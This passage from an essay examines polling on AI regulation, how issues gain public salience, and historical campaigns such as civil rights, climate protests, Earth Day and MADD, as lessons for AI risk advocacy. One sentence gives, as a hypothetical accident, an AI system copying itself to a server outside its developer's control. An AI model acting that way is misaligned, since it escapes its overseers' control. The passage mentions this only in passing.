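| Government audits of AI already in use | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) | 80% | 86% |
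| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 74% | 79% |

Average support was less than two percentage points lower with the arguments than without them. The wording changed between surveys, and public opinion may have changed too (the University of Maryland had found 81% support for the weapons treaty in 2024, also after presenting arguments). Still, this is fairly good evidence that hearing opposing arguments once doesn't eliminate support for moderate AI rules.

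A real opposing campaign would be harder to resist. Respondents read each opposing argument once, usually followed by another argument in favour, whereas a campaign can repeat its best argument for months and have a trusted politician deliver it. It might begin with the claim that testing would let federal officials build their own biases into AI, which convinced 69% of respondents and 73% of Republicans. The proposals were also modest compared with what AI risk campaigns want. A worldwide halt to frontier development would cost far more and give opponents much more to criticise.

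### The minority that acts

In a 1990 article, the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that most people attach great personal importance to only a few political issues, and that these issues differ from person to person. The people who care strongly about an issue make up its "issue public." Krosnick found that they hold steadier opinions on the issue than everyone else, see more clearly where candidates differ on it, and rely on it more when they vote. Politicians may therefore hear little about a policy that 80% of people support if few of those supporters care strongly about it.

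To find AI's issue public, researchers would need to ask people how much AI matters to them personally, then check whether those who care a lot also know the candidates' positions and vote on them. A rough first look comes from The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which only about 2% both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues.

That is about a third of the 6% who prioritised AI. Rounding makes this very uncertain, and the true share in the sample could be anywhere from a sixth to about half. But many people who care most about AI politically seem to have other reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres, and some may simply be enthusiastic about the technology. If the issue public grows, AI risk campaigns can't assume that new members will share their goals. It may well be growing already. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had gained more importance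 over the previous year than any other issue it tracked, although AI still ranked 29th of 39.

Some people have explained in their own words why they don't give AI priority. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company leaders, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers and categorised the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

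Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other issues mattered more. Of those who disagreed, 36% gave this reason, and many of them mentioned climate change. The idea that AI would cause extinction was rejected by 23%, and 22% wrote that AI was not a threat yet. About half said that other issues mattered more, that AI was not a threat yet, or both. Only 9% argued that humans would keep AI under control.

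Many of these people might support AI regulation. One wrote that the government had higher-priority tasks, but someone can believe that and still favour safety tests. The result is useful to campaigners because it suggests that a good part of the opposition to the statement was about ranking and timing. It is weaker evidence about the public as a whole, since the 36% of those who disagreed make up only 11% of the full sample. The statement also made this objection more likely by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent noted in 2023 that Siri still struggled to take down text messages, which is a less convincing reason to wait now.

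Although 59% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, almost nobody names AI when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem. As with importance ratings, people could agree without ranking any other issue lower.

### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on gun buyers won less support in three state referendums than in national polls. In the mid-2010s, between 80% and 90% of Americans told pollsters that they favoured checks on all gun buyers. The referendums proposed extending the checks to most private sales. Washington approved its measure in 2014 with 59% of the vote. In 2016, Nevada approved one with just over 50%, and Maine rejected one, with 48% in favour.

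If support began at 85% in each state, Washington had lost 30% of that support by election day, Nevada 41% and Maine 43%. The table applies the same proportional losses to three AI policies, counting "just under two-thirds" as 65%.

| If support shrank as it did in | Safety standards (86%) | Treaty on large-scale AI (77%) | Immediate pause (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 60% | 54% | 45% |
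| Nevada | 51% | 46% | 39% |
| Maine | 49% | 44% | 37% |

Support in polls isn't a forecast of referendum results, because people who vote in referendums differ from people who answer polls, and ballot measures can contain details that poll questions leave out. The measures on gun sales, for example, included rules on some loans and transfers between private individuals. A voter could sincerely favour checks on gun sales and still dislike the text on the ballot. Something similar would probably happen with AI, because a law has to define which systems it covers and who enforces it.

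Millions of gun owners also saw the background-check measures as a threat to something they already had, and a national organisation was ready to mobilise them. AI companies have no comparable mass membership, so support for AI rules might hold up better in that respect. But AI safety groups might face an industry with far more money than they have, which could weaken support further. Supporters of background checks lost ground even though they outspent their opponents in all three states.

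A referendum also removes much of the salience problem, since everyone who votes on the measure has to take a side, however little they care about it. Support for background checks was still lower in the vote than in the polls. At least some of the people who told pollsters they agreed must have agreed only weakly, or agreed with something vaguer than the proposed law.

### Busy or lukewarm

A large gap between support for a policy and the priority voters give its issue is normal. Echelon Insights let voters pick two issues from 16, so the shares could total at most 200%, or an average of 12.5% per issue. A policy with 80% support on an average issue would have a gap of at least 67.5 points. Only 4% of voters picked AI, so an AI policy with 80% support would have a gap of 76 points. Most of that gap comes from limiting voters to two issues, and at most 8.5 points come from AI's low ranking.

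The size of the gap between support and priority doesn't show whether people agree with AI regulation but are busy with other things, or agree only weakly. Either group would tell a pollster that they favour safety standards and then name the cost of living as their main concern. The difference would show only after a campaign had made AI prominent. The voting model in the first section implies that a politician would then gain from backing restrictions only if most of the people whose votes depend on AI still favoured them.

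The trade-off polls and the Maryland survey give some reason to expect that support for moderate rules would hold up, though the evidence is weaker for a pause or a ban. All of this evidence comes from a time when few people based their vote on AI and opponents had little need to win over the public. A campaign that made AI more salient would give opponents more reason to try to change public opinion.

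## How events, news coverage, politicians and campaigns raise an issue's salience

People come to see an issue as more important when conditions change, a sudden event exposes a danger, news organisations cover it more, or politicians and movements promote it. AI risk campaigns directly control only their own promotion, though they can try to influence coverage and prepare for events. These causes usually occur together, so researchers need methods that separate a campaign's effect from the others.

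### How each cause reaches the public

People notice some changes in conditions without journalists, as when a driver sees the price of petrol while filling her tank. Other issues are "unobtrusive", meaning that they don't directly affect most people. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, report that the evidence for media influence is stronger for unobtrusive issues, such as foreign policy and government scandals. People experience some effects of AI directly, as when a translator loses work. But nobody has experienced human extinction, so people can learn about that danger only from the news, politicians, campaigners or one another.

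A focusing event is a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, public outrage at the visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and nuclear power had already divided politicians.

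Some AI accidents could be easier for journalists to cover than others. Reporters could interview the patients if an AI-run cyberattack closed a hospital, but a television crew would have little to film if an AI system copied itself to a server outside its developer's control.

News organisations signal an issue's importance through routine choices, such as which story leads the bulletin and how large the headline is. When attention from the media, politicians or campaigns changes which issues people think are important, researchers call this agenda setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

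Politicians can promote an issue. In September 1989, President George H. W. Bush held up a bag of crack cocaine during a televised address on drugs. That month, 64% of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem in a New York Times/CBS News poll. Within about a year, around 10% did. In 1995, Jeffrey Cohen reported a similar pattern for State of the Union addresses. Public concern about a subject rose with the attention a president gave it, but outside foreign policy the effect didn't last until the end of the year.

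Movements have a harder time getting attention, because television networks don't interrupt their schedules for them. Passersby see a protest directly, but almost everyone else learns of it only if someone reports it or posts about it.

### Coverage and real conditions

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the first direct test of agenda setting during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with the news those voters could get. The issues ranked almost identically in the voters' answers and in the news, with a correlation above +0.96 (+1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). But they compared only five broad issues, and a close match is easier to get with so few. In a later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 studies of agenda setting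 and puts the great majority of correlations at +0.5 or higher.

A correlation like this doesn't show that news coverage changes what readers care about. Editors may cover what their readers already care about, or editors and readers may both be reacting to the same war. Studying periods when coverage didn't track events can help separate these explanations.

In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), Funkhouser compared a decade of news magazine coverage with answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question and with what was actually happening on each issue. Coverage correlated with public opinion at +0.78. It matched reality less closely, since stories about Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did. In a companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), Funkhouser concluded that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved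 attention at the time they got it.

Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while official statistics showed crime falling. Weaver and colleagues describe research by Salma Ghanem that found a correlation of +0.70 between newspaper coverage of crime and public concern over two and a half years. The correlation was slightly higher for stories that presented crime as a threat to ordinary people (+0.78) and for stories about crimes in Texas (+0.73). These differences are too small to be strong evidence, but people plausibly worry more about crimes that happen nearby or could happen to them.

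The reverse happened with AIDS. Scientists published the first account of the disease in June 1981, and cases multiplied, but the American media took four years to give it major coverage. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, collected 110 national polls with questions about the disease. Pollsters ran six of these in 1983, none in 1984 and 13 in 1985. So pollsters also tend to follow the news, and an issue can be missing from the polling record because nobody asked about it.

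In 1985, Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar tried to separate the effect of television news on public concern from the effect of economic conditions. They tracked coverage of energy, inflation and unemployment alongside public concern and indicators such as prices and the unemployment rate. Even after they accounted for conditions, coverage often predicted concern, especially when the story led the bulletin, though unemployment was an exception. This suggests that viewers were probably responding to the news and not just to their own economic circumstances. They also found that the influence ran mainly from coverage to concern.

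That last finding doesn't hold everywhere. Valenzuela and Arriagada's *Politics without Citizens* followed crime, unemployment, health, poverty and education in Chile from 2000 to 2005, and found that the public, television news and the president influenced one another. A statistical approach has the advantage of using real news and real opinion, but researchers can account only for conditions they have measured.

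Trippenbach and colleagues observe that years of AI coverage have produced no mass mobilisation. This is consistent with agenda-setting theory, which doesn't imply that every kind of coverage makes people see a problem. In Germany in 1990, readers of the tabloid Bild came to see the problems of the former East Germany as less important even as the paper covered them more. One explanation, reported by Weaver and colleagues, is that Bild's stories were full of optimistic predictions. Stories about impressive new AI products could have the same effect.

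McCombs argues that people learn priorities from the news mainly when they have a high "need for orientation", meaning that a subject seems relevant to them and they feel uncertain about it. In one study, the correlation between newspaper coverage and readers' priorities was 0.29 among people with a low need for orientation and 0.68 among those with a high need. Someone who thinks superintelligence has nothing to do with her life may read about it for years without making it a higher priority.

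### Experiments with the news

Researchers can determine the direction of influence by changing the news themselves. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) describes experiments in 1980 and 1981 in which the researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch television news in converted offices at Yale. Participants believed they were watching the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had removed some stories and inserted others from an archive.

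In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes over four days, and 15 people saw none. Both groups rated the importance of eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last. Defence rose from sixth place to second among those who saw the stories, while its position was stable in the other group.

The researchers combined four questions into a scale from 4 to 20. After they adjusted for people's earlier answers, concern about defence was 1.69 points higher in the group that saw the stories, about a tenth of the scale's range. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw defence stories, and pollution from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories. Stories about inflation had no detectable effect, probably because participants already rated it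 at 18.5 out of 20. This is mildly encouraging for AI campaigns, because an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise.

The estimates are rough because there were so few participants. In the first experiment, concern about pollution ended up 1.18 points lower in the defence group than in the other group, even though neither group saw extra stories about pollution. That difference was not statistically significant. It could be noise, or the defence stories could have drawn people's attention away from pollution. Participants also rated the problems separately instead of choosing between them, and they answered only a day after the last broadcast.

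*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a much larger test outside the laboratory. The researchers spent nearly five years winning the trust of 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to have similar news, then randomly chose one of them for publication. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

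An average of about three extra articles raised the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day, or 4,442 posts. The effect faded to around zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7% of one normal day's volume and about 10% of a week's. About 3,300 additional people joined the discussion on the first day, so the rise didn't come only from regular posters writing more.

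This is strong evidence that coverage causes public discussion, because the random choice of week had nothing to do with events or public mood. It is also evidence for campaigns that a few small outlets acting together can have a measurable national effect. However, Twitter users don't represent the whole public, and people who post about immigration don't necessarily rank it above inflation. The researchers also favoured quiet weeks, when articles had less competition from other news than they would during a war.

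Both sides of a debate may gain from the extra attention. *The Public Agenda*, an introduction to agenda-setting research, notes that heavy coverage of abortion is likely to make the issue more important to people without determining which side they take. This is roughly right, although King and colleagues found that opinion in the Twitter discussion moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the published articles. They couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had started posting.

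### What a rise after a protest can show

Suppose an AI company discloses a serious accident on Monday. Newspapers cover it all week, a senator calls for hearings, and campaigners hold a rally on Saturday. In the next poll, 3% of people name AI as the top problem, up from 1%. The campaigners might have caused all, some or none of that rise. They may even have chosen that Saturday because they saw interest growing.

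Comparing cities with and without rallies can't show whether the rallies raised concern, because campaigners organise where they already have supporters, and concern might have grown faster in those cities anyway. Researchers need to find something that made a protest larger, or made people hear about it sooner, and was unrelated to how much they already cared.

Rain can provide one. Fewer people attend a rally in bad weather, and a shower on one particular day has little to do with local politics. Imagine that 1,000 people attend the average rally in dry cities and 600 in wet ones, and that afterwards 3.0% of residents in dry cities name the issue as the top problem, compared with 2.6% in wet ones. The estimated effect of an extra protester is the difference in opinion divided by the difference in attendance:

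effect = (3.0 − 2.6) / (1,000 − 600) = 0.001 percentage points

The calculation gives 0.1 points for every 100 extra protesters. It works only if rain affects opinion solely through the rally. Cities where it often rains may differ politically from drier ones, so researchers compare places with the same usual chance of rain.

Andreas Madestam and colleagues used this method in a 2013 study of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Dry weather led to larger rallies and, in the 2010 elections, more Republican votes. Each additional protester produced well over one additional vote. But the extra votes may not have come from salience, since dry weather also left the movement better organised locally. The method needs many rallies on the same day, so it doesn't work for a movement that holds only a handful each year.

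Another approach is to compare people who answered a long-running survey just before a protest with people who answered just after. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl did this in 2024 with German climate protests and found that concern about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. They measured concern, so the effect on how people rank climate change against other issues could well be smaller.

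An effect that small is difficult to detect. In AP-NORC's October poll, 35% called AI important to their vote. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-point rise from that level, a pollster would need to interview about 25,000 people before the protest and a different 25,000 after it, assuming simple random samples. Interviewing the same people both times would reduce the number. A campaign that commissions an ordinary poll of 1,000 people after a rally will learn almost nothing about the rally's effect.

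The before-and-after comparison also fails if something else happens on the same day. Researchers can check for this with placebo issues, which the protest shouldn't affect. If concern about AI rises by 3 points after a rally, but concern about pensions and crime rises by 2, people have probably become more worried in general, and the rally accounts for about 1 point at most. Placebo issues can't rule out every other explanation. In the example of the Monday accident, the news would raise concern about AI but not about pensions, just as a successful rally would.

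Campaigners could get better evidence by copying the method of King and colleagues. They could pair similar cities, toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets advertisements or a rally first, and survey both before the second city's turn. This would measure the effect of local activity, but not of national coverage, which reaches both cities at once. To measure that too, the campaign would have to randomise the weeks in which it sought national coverage.

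### Why attention fades

In a 1972 essay on American environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public takes little notice. Next, often after a dramatic event, people discover the problem and feel confident that society can solve it. Then they learn how much a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest then falls as some people become discouraged and others feel threatened or bored. Finally, the issue gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals.

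Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people didn't suffer from the problem, if the arrangements causing it also greatly benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was no longer exciting. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first condition, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. It also meets the second, because people use AI at work and companies profit from it. It is harder to predict whether the issue will stay exciting, because journalists keep having new AI systems to write about.

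The third stage is especially dangerous for a campaign that wants a worldwide halt. If a halt seemed likely, companies and politicians would have reason to talk about losses more personal than slower AI development, and some early supporters might withdraw their support.

A brief burst of attention can still have lasting effects because, as Downs pointed out, agencies and programmes set up while the public is enthusiastic often keep working after the enthusiasm has gone. A campaign that won a permanent AI inspectorate during a few months of public alarm might have achieved more than one that kept AI in the news for years.

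AIDS stayed prominent for longer than Downs's cycle would suggest. Rogers and colleagues write that a news story often lasts less than a month, because coverage stops when journalists run out of new information. After 1985, AIDS kept returning to the news through different topics, including children with the disease, civil rights and medical research. As interest in one fell, interest in another rose, so total coverage remained fairly high. AI could follow the same pattern, with attention moving between jobs, chatbots and children, data centres, and loss of control. An AI risk campaign would then have to accept that the public would spend much of the time discussing other parts of the subject.

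### Wars and prices

Issues also lose attention when other stories displace them. A news bulletin has a fixed length, so adding one story means cutting another. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found good evidence of this in a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how badly survivors need help, so the likely explanation is that coverage of the Games displaced coverage of the disasters.

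Wars compete especially strongly with other issues because they can dominate the news and raise prices at the same time. In June 2006, 27% of Americans named the war in Iraq as the country's most important problem, and 11% named fuel prices (Gallup, 2006).

The 2026 war with Iran has taken up less of the public's list of concerns, and it does not easily explain AI's low ranking. A larger share of Americans gave answers in Gallup's technology category in April, when 8% named the war, than in July, when fewer did. If the war had been crowding out AI, the technology category should have risen as mentions of the war fell, although differences this small may be chance. AI also ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's survey the year before the war.

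The war may have had more influence on which AI stories journalists had time to cover. Even without the war, the cost of living would compete strongly with AI for people's attention. People are reminded of prices every time they shop, whereas a campaign has to pay or work for each reminder about AI.

### Proposals that are ready in advance

Political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy to study why some ideas reach the point of decision. In a 1984 book, he described three largely independent processes: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and political conditions change through elections and shifts in public mood. When a pressing problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly.

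Specialists can't design, test and build support for a complicated law in a few weeks, so focusing events help people who already have a proposal. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress could draw on 14 years of argument over oil spill bills. Supporters often attach an old proposal to a newer problem. Advocates of urban public transport presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and later for the energy shortage.

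An AI disaster wouldn't necessarily help the people who had warned about it. Suppose attackers used an AI system to black out a large city for two days. Power companies might use the blackout to argue for money to protect the grid, generals might use it to argue for more capable defensive AI, and campaigners would use it to argue for a halt to frontier development. To compete, the campaigners would need a written proposal that defined which systems the halt covered, who would inspect the data centres and what would happen if another country refused to join.

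## Historical issues that rose through campaigning and those that rose through events

Campaigners don't always have to wait for a disaster. Some movements have arranged confrontations that became national news, and others have used an accident to win attention for a cause they already had. But an issue can also rise because of events or politicians, with campaigners taking the credit afterwards. Asking the same five questions about each case helps to tell these histories apart:

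- When did the issue rise in polls?
- When did the campaign start?
- Did a particular event trigger the rise?
- Were conditions getting worse at the time?
- Did the salience last, and did it bring policy?

The timing of a rise in an issue's salience doesn't prove what caused it, but it does rule out some explanations. If the rise began before a campaign did, the campaign can't have started it. If a campaign had already been running for years under much the same conditions, something else must explain the timing, such as an accident or a change of tactics.

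### Protests planned for television

The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, takes these figures from polls by several companies. In Gallup's own polls, the share naming race peaked at 52% that September, after the March on Washington (Gallup, *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem*).

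The movement was much older than this rise, and segregation hadn't suddenly got worse in early 1963. The movement had already pushed race up the list once, in 1957, when nine Black students enrolled at a white high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and President Eisenhower sent troops to keep order. That year 27% named race as the top problem. Because the country was almost 89% white, the polls mostly reflect white people's views of what was important. Black Americans had good reason to rank the problem higher all along.

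The trigger came in the spring of 1963, when police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, and the pictures appeared across the country. As Wasow describes, civil rights leaders picked Birmingham, and later Selma, because they expected short-tempered local police chiefs to react in ways that would shock white moderates. Selma was also close to television stations in Montgomery. Organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

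Wasow collected almost 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers and about 400,000 pages of debate in Congress to find out whether protests led the news or followed it. He then ran Granger causality tests, which check whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. For example, a researcher might use yesterday's count of civil rights headlines to predict today's. If adding yesterday's protests makes the prediction significantly better, protests are said to "Granger-cause" headlines.

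Nonviolent protests helped predict the next day's headlines and congressional speeches about civil rights, as well as public opinion a month later. Wasow checked the method by testing pairs that shouldn't be related, such as nonviolent protests and headlines about riots, and found no significant relationship in 17 of 18 tests. Presidential campaigns seem to have mattered less than protests, because news coverage and public concern were flat or falling before the period's elections.

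These tests are not conclusive. Organisers might time marches to coincide with expected debates in Congress, in which case the protests would predict coverage that would have appeared anyway. The results for public opinion are weaker than those for headlines, because pollsters asked the question at irregular intervals and Wasow had to estimate opinion for the months in between.

Protests seem to have changed votes as well. Wasow estimates that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests and fell in counties near protests where demonstrators used violence. For the second finding, he could use rain, as researchers did with the Tea Party rallies. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, and rain made them less likely. In counties that were at least 90% white, the rain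 comparison suggests that a nearby violent protest reduced the Democratic share by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain before the assassination, or later that month when few people were protesting, had no detectable effect on the vote, which makes the estimate more believable. Wasow's other methods give smaller losses, some below 2 points.

He also simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, won about 75% of the simulations. This result assumes that all the votes Humphrey regained would have come from Richard Nixon. Too few nonviolent protests took place that month for a similar rain test, so the best causal evidence concerns the damage from violent protest. The evidence that nonviolent protest helped comes from comparisons between similar counties.

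Violent protests drew attention, but much of it went to crime and disorder rather than civil rights. The share of Americans who named crime, riots or related problems rose from single figures to about 41% in August 1967. Stories about violent protests used words like "police" and "violence" more often, while stories about nonviolent protests used "march" and "civil rights" more often, even when the police had been violent. An AI risk campaign that turned to sabotage could likewise raise the salience of public order.

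Public concern about civil rights stayed high for longer than the phrase "media spike" suggests. In several Gallup polls between September 1963 and September 1964, at least a quarter of respondents named race as the country's most important problem, and the share was sometimes above 40% around the time Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. By May 1966 it had fallen to 9%, with Vietnam at 45% and the cost of living at 16%, as the Nixon Foundation (2008) reports from Gallup's records. The Voting Rights Act had become law in August 1965, and PBS reports that 76% had favoured a voting rights law that April. Some people may have stopped naming civil rights because they thought Congress had dealt with it, and both laws stayed in force after public attention moved on.

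### Climate protests in Britain

Extinction Rebellion, a British group that uses mass civil disobedience, also tried to make news by provoking arrests. In mid-April 2019, 17% of Britons put the environment among the three most important issues facing the country, according to Dazed. About seven weeks later, in June, 27% did, behind Brexit (67%) and health (32%). Among people aged 18 to 24, the June figure was 45%. YouGov thought the group's April protests in London had undoubtedly helped raise concern.

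Much of the rise came before the largest protests began, though. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, fewer than 10% typically chose the environment in such polls in earlier years, so the issue had already gained at least 7 points. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Sweden in August 2018. In October, the UN's climate panel published a widely reported warning about the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and Extinction Rebellion launched later that month. British pupils were striking by the following February. All of these could have contributed, but the polls don't show how much each did.

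The April protests were also well timed, whether by luck or by design. Britain had just postponed Brexit and Parliament was on holiday, so journalists had room for another story. That same week, the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change. Global emissions were still rising, but the climate did not change enough in seven weeks to explain a jump of this size.

Better evidence comes from research covering a longer period, described in an LSE (London School of Economics) blog post. Public attention to the environment predicts later protest, and a surge of protest predicts more attention in the following months. Attention was linked to the size of protests, not the number of arrests. This weakens the case for Extinction Rebellion's strategy, which relied on disruption, and for any AI group's plan to imitate it. The matter isn't settled, though, because big protests also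 tend to produce more arrests, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Many more Britons were concerned about climate change than saw the environment as a top priority. Global Citizen reports a July 2019 Ipsos MORI poll in which 85% were concerned about climate change, including 52% who were very concerned. The share who were very concerned was about twice the share who had put the environment among their top three issues.

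In May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and in June Parliament wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. Ministers had asked their official advisers about such a target in October 2018, a week after the UN climate panel's report, so a proposal was nearly ready when the protests came. The protests may have made the target easier to pass, but they didn't cause the government to consider it. The environment fell down the public's list of concerns during the pandemic in 2020, but recovered by the UN climate summit in Glasgow in 2021.

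### An oil spill and Earth Day

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give most attention. Air and water pollution came ninth, chosen by 17%. In late April 1970 it came second, chosen by 53%, three points behind crime. The research institute Resources for the Future, which reports both polls, says many other surveys from 1969 and 1970 found a similar rise.

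Nixon and Humphrey said almost nothing about the environment in the 1968 presidential campaign, according to The Wilson Quarterly. In January 1969, an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, and oil covered the beaches. Smithsonian Magazine describes the spill as a catalyst for a movement that already existed but was fragmented and had no common name.

Senator Gaylord Nelson proposed a national day of teaching and protest after seeing the damage from the 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill, and some 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. A book chapter, *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, argues that the day helped build the environmental movement as well as showing its strength, because it brought together activists who had worked separately and persuaded many Americans that smog, pesticides and sprawl were parts of a single crisis.

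It is hard to tell how much of the rise in concern came from the spill and how much from Earth Day. Gallup's two polls were five years apart, and the second took place just after Earth Day, when coverage was probably at its heaviest. The other surveys show that concern was already rising in 1969, so Earth Day can't explain all of the rise. Worsening pollution can't explain all of it either, because American rivers and city air had been filthy for decades and pollution didn't triple in those five years.

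Whether the environment stayed salient depends on the survey question. In Harris polls that let people name problems in their own words, mentions of pollution fell sharply after 1970. By the mid-1990s they had almost vanished. *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day* (Bowman, 1996) reports that CBS News and the New York Times asked about the most important problem ten times between January 1994 and January 1995, and the environment reached 1% only once. Yet the share of people who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976.

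Bowman gives some evidence that the success of the new laws was not why people stopped naming the environment. In a December 1994 poll of people who had voted that year, 6% named the environment as important to their choice. When the pollster asked the others why they hadn't, 35% said other issues were more urgent, and only 8% said enough had been done already.

Within three years of Earth Day, the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency, a much stronger Clean Air Act and a Clean Water Act. The laws lasted after public attention faded, which fits Downs's point that institutions set up during a burst of enthusiasm can outlive it.

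### Drunk driving

In May 1980 a repeat drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter in California. Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year, and by 1985 it had more than 600,000 members and donors and a budget of nearly $10 million. Such crashes happened every day, so her daughter's death became a national focusing event only after Lightner made people pay attention to it.

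Over the same period, the share of Americans who were very concerned about drunk driving rose from 67% in 1979 to 91% in 1982, according to Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*. Yanovitzky used a computer to classify thousands of news stories and found an average of seven a month about drunk driving between 1978 and 1980. Coverage climbed quickly after a statistical break in September 1981. Activists appeared in 8 stories in the three years before 1981 and in 350 over the next four.

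These counts don't show that MADD was solely responsible. Officials appeared in 341 stories between 1981 and 1984, almost as many as activists did, and about 82% of the stories that mentioned activists also mentioned officials. Federal agencies had been studying drunk driving since the late 1960s and had paid for enforcement projects in 35 communities in the 1970s, but the press had shown little interest. The activists gave journalists bereaved parents to interview and a villain, and officials had statistics and proposals ready when reporters called.

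Drunk driving was not getting noticeably worse. Yanovitzky reports that alcohol was involved in 57% of traffic deaths in 1977, and Hedlund, in *Partners in progress*, gives the same figure for 1982. Alcohol-related deaths then fell by 34%, from 25,170 in 1982 to 16,580 in 1994. Hedlund credits activists with raising the issue on the national agenda, but lists new laws, stricter enforcement and stiffer sentences among the causes of the fall.

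There is no good evidence that drunk driving was ever among the top national problems in answers to the most-important-problem question. The 91% figure measures only concern. Even in 1994, 60% told the pollster Roper that drunk drivers were a very serious threat. Fewer people, 47%, said the same of pollution, which was near zero as a top problem in Bowman's figures.

MADD still got much of what it wanted. In 1984 Congress passed a law that made states raise the drinking age to 21 or lose federal transport money, according to Gallup. So a campaign can win legislation without making its issue a national priority, which counts against the simplest version of the salience argument.

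MADD had advantages that an AI risk campaign would struggle to copy. In polls from 1982 to 1993, well over 90% of Americans favoured heavier penalties, and 96% of news stories were favourable to measures against drunk driving. Almost nobody wanted to defend drunk drivers in public. MADD blamed the driver and left the alcohol industry largely alone, so the industry had little reason to fight, and its representatives appeared in under 1% of stories. A group that wants to halt frontier AI development can't leave the AI industry alone. Parents who say a chatbot harmed their child may be able to play Lightner's part, but the law that would satisfy them might have nothing to do with superintelligence.

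### When politicians go first

Public concern about drugs rose further than concern about any other issue here. *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s* reports that in polls by the New York Times and CBS News, the share of Americans who named drugs as the top problem rose from 2% in April 1986 to 13% in August. It reached 64% in September 1989, the month of President Bush's televised speech.

The death of the basketball star Len Bias in June 1986 helped start this rise in public concern about drugs. He died after taking cocaine, two days after a professional team drafted him. Crack, a cheap, smokable form of cocaine, was also spreading, and it brought violence to some cities. Conditions in those cities were getting worse, but federal surveys found that fewer Americans overall were using illegal drugs at the end of the decade than in the middle.

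Public concern about drugs seems to match news coverage more closely than it matches drug use. Fan (1996), in *News media framing sets public opinion*, found that press descriptions of drugs as a crisis could explain the swings in public opinion between 1985 and 1994. The evidence is a correlation over time, so journalists may also have used the word "crisis" more when they saw their readers were worried.

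It is also unclear how far the president led. In his 1989 *Address to the Nation on the National Drug Control Strategy*, Bush said "all of us agree" that drugs were the gravest domestic threat, which suggests he was partly joining an existing concern. A Bureau of Justice Statistics table shows that 27% of respondents to Gallup's poll that May had named drug abuse as the top problem. *Dealing With Narcotics, Dealing Out the Poor*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the time, argued that Bush was only reacting, because Congress had passed the law that required him to draft a strategy.

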